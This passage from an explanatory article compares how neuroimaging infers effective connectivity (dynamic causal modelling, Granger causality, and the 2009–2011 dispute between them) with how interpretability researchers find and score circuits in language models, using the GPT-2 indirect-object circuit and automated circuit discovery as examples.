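# What neuroimaging's disputes over connectivity models teach about validating circuit hypotheses in language models

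## What are effective connectivity and circuit hypotheses, and why compare them?

Effective connectivity is the directed influence of one brain region on another. Neuroscientists can't observe it directly in a living human brain, so they infer it by fitting statistical models to brain scans. A circuit hypothesis is a similar claim about an artificial neural network. It states that a specified subset of the network's components and connections (a circuit), working in a stated way, produces the network's behaviour on a task. Such hypotheses come from mechanistic interpretability, a young field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, especially language models.

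Neuroimaging researchers have argued about effective connectivity for two decades. Much of that argument concerns the reasoning and would arise for any system with many interacting parts. Circuit claims rest on similar reasoning, so interpretability researchers have reason to look at how the brain-imaging criticisms fared. Brains and language models also differ a great deal, so researchers need to check whether each criticism applies to circuits.

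### What a brain scan records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When a brain region becomes active, it uses more oxygen, but blood flow increases by more than is needed to replace it, so the region ends up with a surplus of oxygenated blood. The scanner can detect this because haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. Researchers call this measurement the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a 2026 review of fMRI, traces the discovery to Ogawa and colleagues, who demonstrated the effect in animal brain tissue in 1990.

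The BOLD signal is slow and faint. After a brief burst of neural activity, it peaks at about 5 to 6 seconds and returns to baseline at 12 to 15, according to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, and in most of the brain it changes by only 0.5% to 1.5%. *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI* notes that the signal can follow a stimulus that cycles as fast as 0.75 times a second. That is faster than early models of the blood response implied, but still much slower than neurons, which work on a scale of milliseconds. The delay makes it harder to tell which region drives another, because if the blood vessels in one region respond a second later than those in another, the BOLD signals can show the two regions in the wrong order.

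Colombo and Weinberger (2017), in *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling*, distinguish three things neuroscientists may mean by a connection. Structural connectivity is the nerve fibres that physically link regions. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence, such as correlation, between the activity of two regions. It has no direction, because if A correlates with B, then B correlates with A. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one region on another, so it does have a direction. If activity in two regions rises and falls together while a person reads, either region may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. The correlation could look the same in all three cases.

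Knowing how neurons are connected is not enough to predict behavior. Colombo and Weinberger quote the neuroscientist Carandini, who says that biologists have long had a full map of the more than 7,000 connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but can still hardly predict what the worm will do.

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) is a widely used method for estimating effective connectivity from BOLD signals. Fales, Song and Lazar (2026), in *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity*, describe how it combines a model of the hidden neural signal with an observation model that converts this signal into the BOLD response a scanner would record. The researcher specifies a set of candidate models, called the model space, and compares them by their model evidence, which is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the model's prior.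 The prior is the probability distribution the researcher gave to the model's parameters before seeing the data.

DCM scales poorly beyond small networks (*Recovering Whole-Brain Causal Connectivity under Indirect Observation*, 2026), so researchers usually have to choose a few brain regions before starting. Granger causality, which measures whether the past of one time series improves prediction of another, works with more regions.

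### What happens inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce a score for every possible next token. A transformer first turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a head might carry a person's name forward to where it is needed to predict the next word. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at each token separately.

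Each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its output back in, so later components receive the sum of what earlier ones wrote. Because the outputs are added, a researcher can remove one attention head's contribution and leave the others unchanged. The *transformer circuits blog* contrasts this with older networks, where each layer passes on only a thoroughly transformed version of its input.

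The order in which a language model's components run is also known in advance. Earlier layers run before later ones, and within a layer the attention heads usually run before the MLP. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for finding circuits typically assume this order, which fixes the direction of every possible link. For example, layer 9 cannot influence layer 2 while the model processes a token. Brain regions commonly send signals both ways, so neuroscientists cannot assume the direction of a link in advance.

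A language model's activations, the intermediate numbers in its computation, are all stored in a computer's memory. A researcher can read any of them, or overwrite one halfway through a run and let the rest of the computation continue. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that this far exceeds what experimenters can do with even the simplest animals, such as *C. elegans*.

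### Ablation, patching and a small example

In the unfinished sentence "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", the natural next word is "Anna". A researcher can measure the model's behaviour by subtracting its score for "Tom" from its score for "Anna". A large positive difference means a strong preference for the right name.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or another uninformative value. If ablating an attention head makes the difference between the two names collapse, the head matters to the task in some way. The choice of replacement can also affect the result. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, a page from a project on standards for interpretability claims, warns that a row of zeros is typically unlike any input later components received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input.

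Activation patching needs a second sentence. Here it could be "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a book to", where the right answer is "Tom". Researchers call the original sentence clean and the altered one corrupted. They save a head's activation from the clean run, insert it into the corrupted run, and see how far the output moves back towards "Anna". Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* gives the standard score:

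score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the difference between the two names' scores in that run. For illustration, suppose the difference is 3 on the clean sentence and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises the corrupted difference to −1.5. The score is then 1.5 divided by 6, or 0.25, so patching this one head restores a quarter of the gap.

Repeating the procedure across the network produces a list of influential components. Further interventions show which of them depend on the output of which others. The result is a directed graph whose nodes are components and whose edges run from each component to those that use its output. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's full graph that is sufficient to produce the behaviour. To test sufficiency,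 researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the remainder reproduces what the full model does.

The best-known circuit handles sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Wang and colleagues found it in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and it consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* describes the mechanism as detecting the duplicated name, suppressing it, and copying the remaining name to the output. A circuit hypothesis includes both the list of heads and the description of the mechanism, and the list could be right while the description is wrong.

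Besides heads and MLPs, nodes can be features, which are patterns of activation that a second network has learned to identify in the language model. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread built graphs of this kind in 2025.

### A shared form of inference

The two practices follow the same outline. A brain-imaging researcher chooses some regions, proposes which of them drive which, scores the proposals against the scans, and reports the best-scoring one as the mechanism behind a mental task. An interpretability researcher chooses a type of component, arrives at a set of edges, scores the resulting circuit against the full model, and reports it as the mechanism behind a behaviour. The practices differ in where the proposals come from. A DCM study often compares models written in advance. Circuit researchers began by patching by hand and then automated the search, as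 *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes, so an algorithm now often prunes the full graph down to a candidate.

In both fields, even choosing which parts to study is a substantive decision. Colombo and Weinberger call the selection of nodes and edges in brain networks "non-trivial" because it depends on the scale of interest, the available data and what the researcher already believes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about artificial networks and recommend treating the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies.

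Several of the correspondences in the table have already been published. *A Path Already Walked*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), matches the three kinds of brain connectivity to three measurable things in a transformer. *Mechanistic Validity* pairs the interventions used in the two fields. The last two rows are inferences from the definitions and have no published source.

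| Brain imaging | Language models | Who draws the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Component (attention head, MLP or feature) | *A Path Already Walked* |
| Connection: structural | Edge: weights | *A Path Already Walked* |
| Connection: functional | Edge: correlation between activations | *A Path Already Walked* |
| Connection: effective | Edge: effect of patching, or an estimate of it from gradients | *A Path Already Walked* |
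| Lesion; stimulation | Ablation; activation patching | Mechanistic Validity |
| Model space | Set of candidate circuits | Inference |
| Model evidence | Faithfulness | Inference; a loose match |

The sources differ on some rows. Mechanistic Validity classifies path patching, a variant that tests one route between components, as functional connectivity. It fits the definition of effective connectivity above, since it involves an intervention and has a direction.

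Model evidence and faithfulness both measure how well a candidate did, but they have little else in common, so the match between them is loose. Model evidence is the probability a model gives to the recorded data. It depends on a prior, and it penalises needless complexity because a model flexible enough to fit almost anything gives less probability to the data that were observed. Faithfulness is measured by an experiment on the network itself. It uses no prior and does not penalise size. The entire network, taken as its own circuit, is perfectly faithful, so researchers have to weigh a circuit's size separately. An argument about model evidence therefore does not automatically apply to faithfulness, though researchers may be able to construct a counterpart.

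### Earlier comparisons of the two fields

Neuroscientists had little evidence that their standard analysis tools accurately described how a neural system works. In 2022, Lindsay suggested testing the tools on artificial networks, where a follow-up experiment can check almost any conclusion.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues argued that interpretability research was meeting problems that cognitive neuroscience had already faced, such as finding a part that affects behaviour and treating its location as an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard fMRI analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper treats interpretability findings as statistical estimates that need testing against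 networks known to lack the mechanism in question.

*A Path Already Walked* focuses on network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a graph. It recommends that field's vocabulary and its null models, which are comparison systems without the claimed structure, but reports no experiments on transformers. Hu and colleagues drew five principles from the parallel histories of the two fields. One is that showing that a component matters is different from showing what it does.

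*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, is less hopeful. It argues that neuroscience's tools work poorly on even modestly complex circuits, so interpretability researchers who borrow them face the same problem.

None of these works is about the disputes over DCM, and there appears to be no published paper that compares DCM with circuit discovery directly. The nearest is *A Path Already Walked*, which applies the concept of effective connectivity to transformers but never mentions DCM. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) runs a causal-discovery algorithm on units inside a language model and keeps only the links found in at least 70% of 1,000 resampled analyses. That algorithm looks for dependencies across time steps, so it is closer to Granger causality than to DCM. Mechanistic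 Validity's *Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* proposes using Granger causality in transformers to find candidate links, which interventions would then check. Comparing DCM with circuit discovery therefore requires combining evidence that each field gathered for its own purposes.

Three criticisms of the brain-imaging methods may also apply to work on circuits. First, critics object that researchers choose which models to compare, so the winner may only be the best of a poor set. Circuit researchers similarly choose which components and edges to consider. Second, critics object that the scores depend on assumptions made beforehand, especially priors. Circuit results may likewise depend on the choice of ablation value and test sentences. Third, critics object that the methods do badly at recovering connections already established by other means. The comparable test for circuit discovery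 methods is how often they find a circuit that someone deliberately built into a network.

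## How does dynamic causal modelling infer connections from brain scans?

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) simulates the scan that each candidate model would produce and checks how well the simulated scan accounts for the real one. *Dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Harrison and Penny, 2003) described the connections with three sets of parameters. That model was still the default for fMRI sixteen years later, according to *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues, 2019).

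### The neural model

The model's central equation describes how activity in the regions changes over time:

dx/dt = (A + Σⱼ uⱼBⱼ)x + Cu

Here x lists the level of activity in each region, and dx/dt is how fast each level is changing. The list u holds the experimental inputs, such as a picture on a screen or an instruction to concentrate. In the simplest case an input equals 1 while it is present and 0 otherwise. The researcher wants to estimate the other three terms:

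- A is the baseline influence of each region on every other, and on itself.
- Bⱼ is the change in those influences while input j is present.
- C is the direct effect of each input on each region.

Because these parameters describe rates of change, their units are hertz, or "per second".

Take two visual regions: V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and V5, which responds to motion. A volunteer watches moving dots (input 1) and sometimes has to pay attention to their motion (input 2). Suppose that attention strengthens the connection from V1 to V5. With invented numbers, the equations could be:

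V1: dx₁/dt = −0.5x₁ + 0.5u₁

V5: dx₂/dt = −0.5x₂ + (0.2 + 0.2u₂)x₁

The −0.5 in each line is a self-connection, which makes activity die away once nothing sustains it. In V5's equation, the first 0.2 belongs to A and the second to B. The 0.5 in front of u₁ belongs to C. While the dots are moving, V1 settles at an activity of 1, where the two terms in its equation cancel. V5 settles at 0.4 without attention and 0.8 with it.

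Attention could double V5's response in other ways. It might act on V5 directly, as an extra input through C. V5 would again reach 0.8 during motion, but it would also become active when the volunteer paid attention to a blank screen, which the first model rules out. Or attention might halve V5's self-connection to −0.25. V5 would still reach 0.8, but its activity would have a half-life of 2.8 seconds instead of 1.4. These three explanations are a small model space. The first two would be hard to tell apart in an experiment that never showed the blank screen.

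Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2010) explain in *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* that "causal" is used in the control theory sense, meaning that the equations describe how activity in one region changes activity in another. The experimenter controls what the volunteer sees and does, but never manipulates V1 or V5. The conclusion that V1 drives V5 therefore comes from comparing models.

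The standard version of DCM also needs those experimental inputs. Without any, it predicts a flat line, so researchers who scan people at rest have to use another version.

### From neural activity to the BOLD signal

A second group of equations, the haemodynamic model, turns each region's activity into a predicted BOLD signal. Active neurons trigger a chemical signal, such as nitric oxide, that widens nearby blood vessels. The model tracks the resulting changes in blood flow, blood volume and deoxygenated haemoglobin, and calculates the BOLD signal from the last two.

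Blood vessels respond faster in some regions than in others, so DCM gives each region its own blood-flow parameters. One is the time blood takes to pass through the region, which is 2 seconds by default. DCM estimates these parameters together with the connections. If the BOLD signal rises in V5 before it rises in V1, DCM can attribute the difference to slower vessels in V1 and still infer that V1 drives V5.

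DCM can find a direction even if it explains delays away, according to Friston, Preller and colleagues (2019). In *Dynamic causal modelling revisited*, they say it is a misconception that DCM depends on the timing of blood responses, and that the useful information lies in small, systematic changes in the size of the responses across regions. The blank screen in the example provides this kind of information, because the models differ in whether they predict any response in V5. Timing would help little anyway, because signals take about 10 to 20 milliseconds to travel between regions, according to Stephan and colleagues, while the scanner in Zeidman and colleagues' example took 3.6 seconds to record each image of the brain.

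### Priors and fitting

Many combinations of connection strengths and blood-flow parameters could produce almost the same scan. DCM uses priors to choose among them. For every connection the researcher switches on, the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so the analysis assumes no connection unless the data support one. In Zeidman and colleagues' guide, the prior gives a 90% probability that the baseline strength of a connection between two regions lies between −0.21 and 0.21 Hz. For the effect of a condition on such a connection, the range is −1.65 to 1.65 Hz. A connection the researcher switches off stays at zero regardless of the data.

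Candidate models of the same regions often differ only in which parameters are allowed to be nonzero. The researcher therefore specifies a hypothesis by setting priors, and the widths of those priors can affect which hypothesis the model comparison favours.

The fitting procedure, variational Laplace, combines the priors with the scan to produce a posterior, the updated probability distribution over the parameters. The equations are too complicated to calculate the posterior exactly, so the procedure assumes that it is a bell curve too, and that the parameters describing the brain are independent of those describing the noise. It then adjusts the two groups in turn until its score, the free energy, stops improving. The search can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Zeidman and colleagues therefore recommend care with strongly nonlinear models,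 and suggest restarting the search from values estimated for the whole group.

Their guide works through data from an experiment in which people judged the meaning of words and pictures. The model had four regions in the frontal lobes, and the type of stimulus could change each region's self-connection. For one volunteer, the self-connection of a region in the left frontal lobe was estimated at −0.17 Hz for pictures and −4.40 Hz for words. Activity in that region therefore had a half-life of about 4 seconds for pictures and 0.16 seconds for words, and the region responded far more to its neighbours when the volunteer was looking at pictures.

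### How DCM scores a model

Once the researcher has fitted the candidates, DCM compares them by their model evidence. For data y, a model m and parameters θ, this is:

p(y|m) = ∫ p(y|θ, m) p(θ|m) dθ

The formula averages the probability of the data over every possible setting of the parameters, giving more weight to settings with higher prior probability. This averaging penalises needless flexibility because most settings of a very flexible model fit any particular scan badly.

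For DCM, nobody can calculate this integral exactly. The free energy, F, approximates its logarithm:

log p(y|m) ≈ F = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy measures how closely the predicted signal matches the recorded one, and complexity measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a single parameter with a bell-shaped distribution, complexity grows with the square of the distance the estimate shifts. A shift of one prior standard deviation adds 0.5, and a shift of two adds 2. Complexity also rises when the data narrow the range of plausible values. In Zeidman and colleagues' volunteer, one connection was estimated at 0.42 Hz under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.125 Hz. The shift alone added about 5.6, so including the connection had to improve accuracy by more than that to be worthwhile.

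Sources differ on how far to trust the approximation. The guide describes the free energy as a lower bound on the log evidence, which would mean that it never overestimates the evidence for a model. The supplement to *An introduction to thermodynamic integration and application to dynamic causal models* says that the bell-curve assumption removes this guarantee. Zeidman and colleagues acknowledge that DCM assumes the free energy is a good proxy for the log evidence, but they say that the match is exact for linear models and that sampling methods have confirmed it for mildly nonlinear ones such as DCM for fMRI.

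The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' evidence, which equals the exponential of the difference in their log evidence. Suppose three models of the V1 and V5 experiment had these scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Complexity | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention strengthens the connection | −115 | 10 | −125 |
| Attention drives V5 directly | −119 | 9 | −128 |
| Attention does both | −114 | 13 | −127 |

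The model with both effects fits best, but its complexity outweighs the improvement, and the first model ranks highest. Its log evidence is 3 higher than the second model's, which gives a Bayes factor of exp(3), or about 20. Stephan and colleagues compare a difference of 3 to the p < 0.05 threshold and say researchers usually treat it as strong evidence. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease, uses a convention in which Bayes factors of 3 to 20 are positive evidence, 20 to 150 are strong, and anything higher is very strong.

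### Declaring a winner

For one volunteer, the winner is the model with the highest free energy. If the researcher considers the models equally likely beforehand, they can convert the scores into probabilities. With only the first two models in the table, the winner has a probability of 95%. Adding the third reduces this to 84%, although neither the data nor the winner has changed. Stephan and colleagues emphasise that any such result depends on which models are compared. They also point out that researchers can't use fMRI evidence to choose between models with different regions. DCM for fMRI analyses only the signals from the chosen regions, so changing the regions changes the data.

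The model that wins a comparison may still explain little of the signal. In Zeidman and colleagues' example, the model explained 17% of the variance on average. They weren't surprised, because they had left the control trials and rest periods out of the model. Stephan and colleagues argue that a poor fit does not by itself lead to false conclusions. They also point out that a complicated model can fit noise, so a good fit does not make a model valid. Both points are fair, but readers of a DCM study still have no absolute standard like the one faithfulness gives for circuits.

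When a study has several volunteers, the researcher must also decide how to combine their results. A fixed-effects analysis assumes that the same model is right for everyone. The researcher adds up each model's log evidence across volunteers, which is the same as multiplying their Bayes factors. One unusual volunteer can decide the result. If the log evidence favours the first model by 2 for each of 19 volunteers and the second by 50 for the twentieth, the total favours the second by 12, a Bayes factor of more than 160,000.

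A random-effects analysis allows different people to have different models, and estimates how common each model is in the population. In this example, it would find the first model more common. Researchers often report the exceedance probability, the probability that one model is more common than every other candidate. Stephan and colleagues recommend random effects where people might perform a task with different strategies, or where a disease varies between patients. They consider fixed effects reasonable for basic physiology that is unlikely to differ between people.

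An exceedance probability can look impressive even when the models are equally common. The protected exceedance probability corrects for this. *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, a study of perception, gives the formula:

protected = (1 − r) × exceedance + r / K

K is the number of models, and r is the probability that all of them are equally common. If there are two models, the exceedance probability is 0.95 and r is 0.4, then the protected exceedance probability is 0.77.

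If no model is clearly the most probable, the researcher can average the connection strengths over all of them, weighting each model by its probability. The researcher can also group the models into families, such as those with a particular connection and those without it, and compare the families. This comparison answers a narrower question, but the answer depends less on the other details of each model.

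### Granger causality

Granger causality, the main rival to DCM, came from economics. To test whether region 1's past improves the prediction of region 2, the researcher fits an equation, which in its simplest form has one step of memory:

y₂(t) = a·y₂(t−1) + b·y₁(t−1) + error

If including the b term significantly improves the prediction, the researcher concludes that region 1 influences region 2. Repeating the test with the regions swapped checks for influence in the other direction. The method requires no theory of blood flow and no list of candidate wiring diagrams, so a researcher can test one region against every other point in the brain. *Effective connectivity* (Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues, 2011) points out that Granger considered better prediction necessary for causation but not sufficient.

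In its basic form, Granger causality treats the BOLD signal as if it were neural activity. *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?* (Wen, Rangarajan and Ding, 2013) lists three obstacles to this: differences in blood-flow delay between regions, slow sampling and noise.

### The exchange of 2009 to 2011

The argument between the two camps began with an experiment on epileptic rats. In *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, David and colleagues (2008) found that Granger causality identified the wrong source of the seizures when they applied it to the raw fMRI signals, but the right one after they mathematically removed the effects of blood flow (deconvolution).

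Friston (2009), in *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, took this as a strong reason to prefer DCM. He argued that "data cannot cause data" because the causes are hidden states of the brain, whereas Granger causality tests only for dependencies between measurements. Regional differences in blood-flow delay can therefore reverse the direction of the inferred influence. He added that almost all brain areas are connected in both directions, at least indirectly, so researchers want to know whether an influence changes with the task, not whether it exists.

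In *The identification of interacting networks in the brain using fMRI*, Roebroeck, Formisano and Goebel (2011) defended the idea that causes come before their effects as essential to any dynamic model of connectivity. They accepted that deconvolution could be important, but warned that it depends on assumptions that need checking. They also saw a weakness in how DCM explains a lag between two regions' signals. The fit will attribute the lag to blood flow, because DCM has much more freedom to adjust the blood-flow delay than the neural delay.

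In *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality*, Friston (2011) apologised for having been "superficial and dismissive" about Granger causality. He said he had never objected to the idea that causes precede their effects, only to the equations used to test it. He agreed that DCM attributes lags in BOLD data to blood flow, but saw this as an advantage because it stops differences in blood flow from distorting the estimated connections. Whether it is an advantage depends on how often those lags really come from blood flow, which researchers can't determine from the scan alone.

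Friston's technical objection concerns networks of three or more regions. In his example, region 2 has no direct connection to region 1, but it influences region 3, which influences region 1. If the scanner takes one image per second, the indirect effect has time to reach region 1 between images. The equation relating successive images then contains a coefficient of −0.044 from region 2 to region 1, although the true connection is zero. A researcher with enough data would report a direct influence that does not exist. The problem gets worse as the gap between images grows. Because it doesn't arise with only two regions, Friston accepted Granger causality, with qualifications, for detecting influence between pairs.

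The exchange was also about whether DCM can discover anything new. Roebroeck and colleagues described Granger causality as exploratory, because it can reveal regions nobody had thought to include, and DCM as confirmatory, because it tests a small set of models the researcher already considers plausible. Friston replied that researchers commonly used DCM to search through hundreds of models. The two sides were talking about different kinds of search, since DCM explores possible connections among regions the researcher has already chosen, but in fMRI it can't search for the regions themselves. Friston agreed that another method has to supply those. Colombo and Weinberger are closer to Roebroeck's view, describing DCM as estimating the parameters of a model the researcher has already specified.

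Roebroeck and colleagues also worried that leaving a region out of the model might make two others appear connected. Friston called this a misconception. He argued that effective connectivity includes indirect influence, so DCM correctly shows an effect if region 1 affects region 2 through an omitted region. His reply works for an omitted intermediary, but it is less convincing when the omitted region drives both of the others and neither influences the other. In that case, the analysis relies on the experimental inputs to stand in for the missing region.

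David also contributed a commentary, *fMRI connectivity, meaning and empiricism*, and Roebroeck and colleagues responded with *Reply to Friston and David* (2011). The series ended with a paper that Valdes-Sosa led and Roebroeck and Friston co-wrote. They reported a consensus that finding effective connectivity means comparing models that separate hidden neural activity from the measured signal. They distinguished the idea that causes precede their effects from the idea that changing a cause changes its effect. They thought researchers could combine the two, and noted that some Granger analyses had already adopted DCM's equations for blood flow.

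Temporal order in the raw BOLD signal is thus poor evidence of influence on its own. Order in the underlying neural activity is better evidence, but researchers have to reconstruct that activity. David's team could use electrical recordings from inside the rats' brains, which studies of people rarely have. Researchers often estimate the blood response from the fMRI data instead, as in *Altered Effective Connectivity of the Primary Motor Cortex in Transient Ischemic Attack*, and the reconstruction is only as accurate as that estimate.

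### How researchers use DCM now

Much recent work uses spectral DCM, which can analyse scans of people at rest. It fits the cross-spectra, which describe how strongly the regions' signals vary together at each frequency. This is much faster than fitting the signals moment by moment. The method assumes that connections stay constant throughout the scan, so it has no B term and can't show them changing.

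Two studies from 2026 show how much these models vary in size. *Central autonomic network-heart interplay in anorexia nervosa* compared 26 patients with 40 healthy people, using a model of six regions. Each region had one parameter for its effect on itself and one for its effect on each of the other five, which makes 36 in total. *The onco-functional reorganization of language network underlying metaplasticity induced by gliomas*, a study of brain tumours, used 24 language regions and therefore 576 parameters.

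Regression DCM can cover the whole brain, with hundreds of regions. It simplifies the neural model to a linear one and, in its original form, assumes the same blood response everywhere. Fitting then becomes a separate linear regression for each region, which a computer can solve quickly. Fixing the blood response removes some of the protection against regional delays that Friston had presented as DCM's main advantage over Granger causality. *The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression*, a 2025 review, describes the extension to large networks as a recent improvement. It also warns that the number of candidate models can become unmanageable when researchers define the model space themselves.

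Many researchers now use Bayesian model reduction instead of fitting every candidate model separately. They fit one model with all the connections of interest switched on, then calculate what the evidence would have been with some switched off. Friston, Litvak and colleagues report in *Bayesian model reduction and empirical Bayes for group (DCM) studies* (2016) that comparing models this way for a group takes a few seconds. For group studies, researchers also increasingly use parametric empirical Bayes. Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues explain in *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 2* (2019) how it feeds each person's estimated connections into a group-level regression, which can test whether a connection varies with, for example, age or diagnosis. *Limitations of Variational Laplace-Based Dynamic Causal Modelling for Multistable Cortical Circuits* (2026) notes that an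 older approach, random-effects model selection, is still common in DCM studies of brief electrical responses.

Researchers who start from a fully connected model don't have to write a short list of wiring diagrams in advance, a practice Roebroeck and colleagues had criticised. They still have to choose the regions and set the priors.

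## How is a circuit found and scored in a language model?

A researcher can test a connection in a language model by changing what it carries and running the model again, whereas a researcher using DCM has to work with whatever the scanner recorded. Algorithms now do most of the searching for circuits, but researchers still have to set them up.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". Tom is the subject and Anna is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The team made its test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and items.

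They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences. However, the logit difference compares only the two names, and the right name's average probability among all possible next words was only 49%. Stricter measures give lower figures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, had GPT-2 small produce the next word itself and found it was right 92% of the time on their sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy for the model.

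To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a second sentence with three unrelated names, such as "Paul and Lucy went to the shop, and Mark gave a book to". They then inserted one head's output from that run into the original run, but only along the direct route to a chosen target. The first target was the model's final scores. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the logit difference. Those three heads became the next target, which led to four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence where they attend. The search ended with 26 heads in seven groups:

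| Group | Claimed role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "Tom" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect, at the second "Tom", that the name has appeared before |
| Induction heads | Detect the same thing, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "Tom" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
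| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles is strongest for the name movers. When the team simulated a name mover attending entirely to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads because it lacked time.

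When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, had started doing the same job. The researchers guessed that this resilience came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by ablating every other head, replacing its activation with its average over the three-name sentences. They left all the MLPs in place. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads depend on parts of the model that the circuit's description leaves out.

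On the first test, faithfulness, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

The second test, completeness, checks whether the circuit is missing parts. Suppose a model has two duplicate mechanisms, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness. Ablating that mechanism in both the circuit and the full model reveals the omission, because the circuit fails while the model can still do the task. When Wang and colleagues ablated random sets of heads and whole groups of heads, the circuit's performance stayed close to the model's. They then searched for the sets whose ablation made the two differ most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference.

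The third test, minimality, checks for parts that do nothing. For every head, the team found a case where removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value. In some of these cases, other heads had already been removed.

They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so on faithfulness alone it beat their proposed circuit. The random and whole-group completeness tests showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

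### What later work found

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Anna had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of Tom did not cause this problem.

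But the isolated circuit does better on this kind of sentence than the full model does. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces this to heads such as 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8), one of the S-inhibition heads. In the full model, this head divides its attention between the second "Anna" and the second "Tom". In the isolated circuit, it attends mostly to "Tom", so the circuit still suppresses the wrong name and returns the right one. The circuit therefore reaches the answer differently from the model, and we can infer little about sentences of this kind from its 87% on the original ones.

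Other checks also gave mixed results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, and that such choices strongly affect the score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six published circuits for preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality. Circuits hard-coded into a network met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

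The circuit is now so well known that an AI agent that appears to find it may only be repeating published accounts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints an answer in which GPT-5 described the circuit by referring to such accounts, although it misattributed a Redwood Research paper to Anthropic.

### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour, sentences and a measure; choosing the units of analysis; and patching repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third:

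1. Start with the model's full graph and a corrupted partner for each sentence.
2. Begin at the output and take its incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted sentence.
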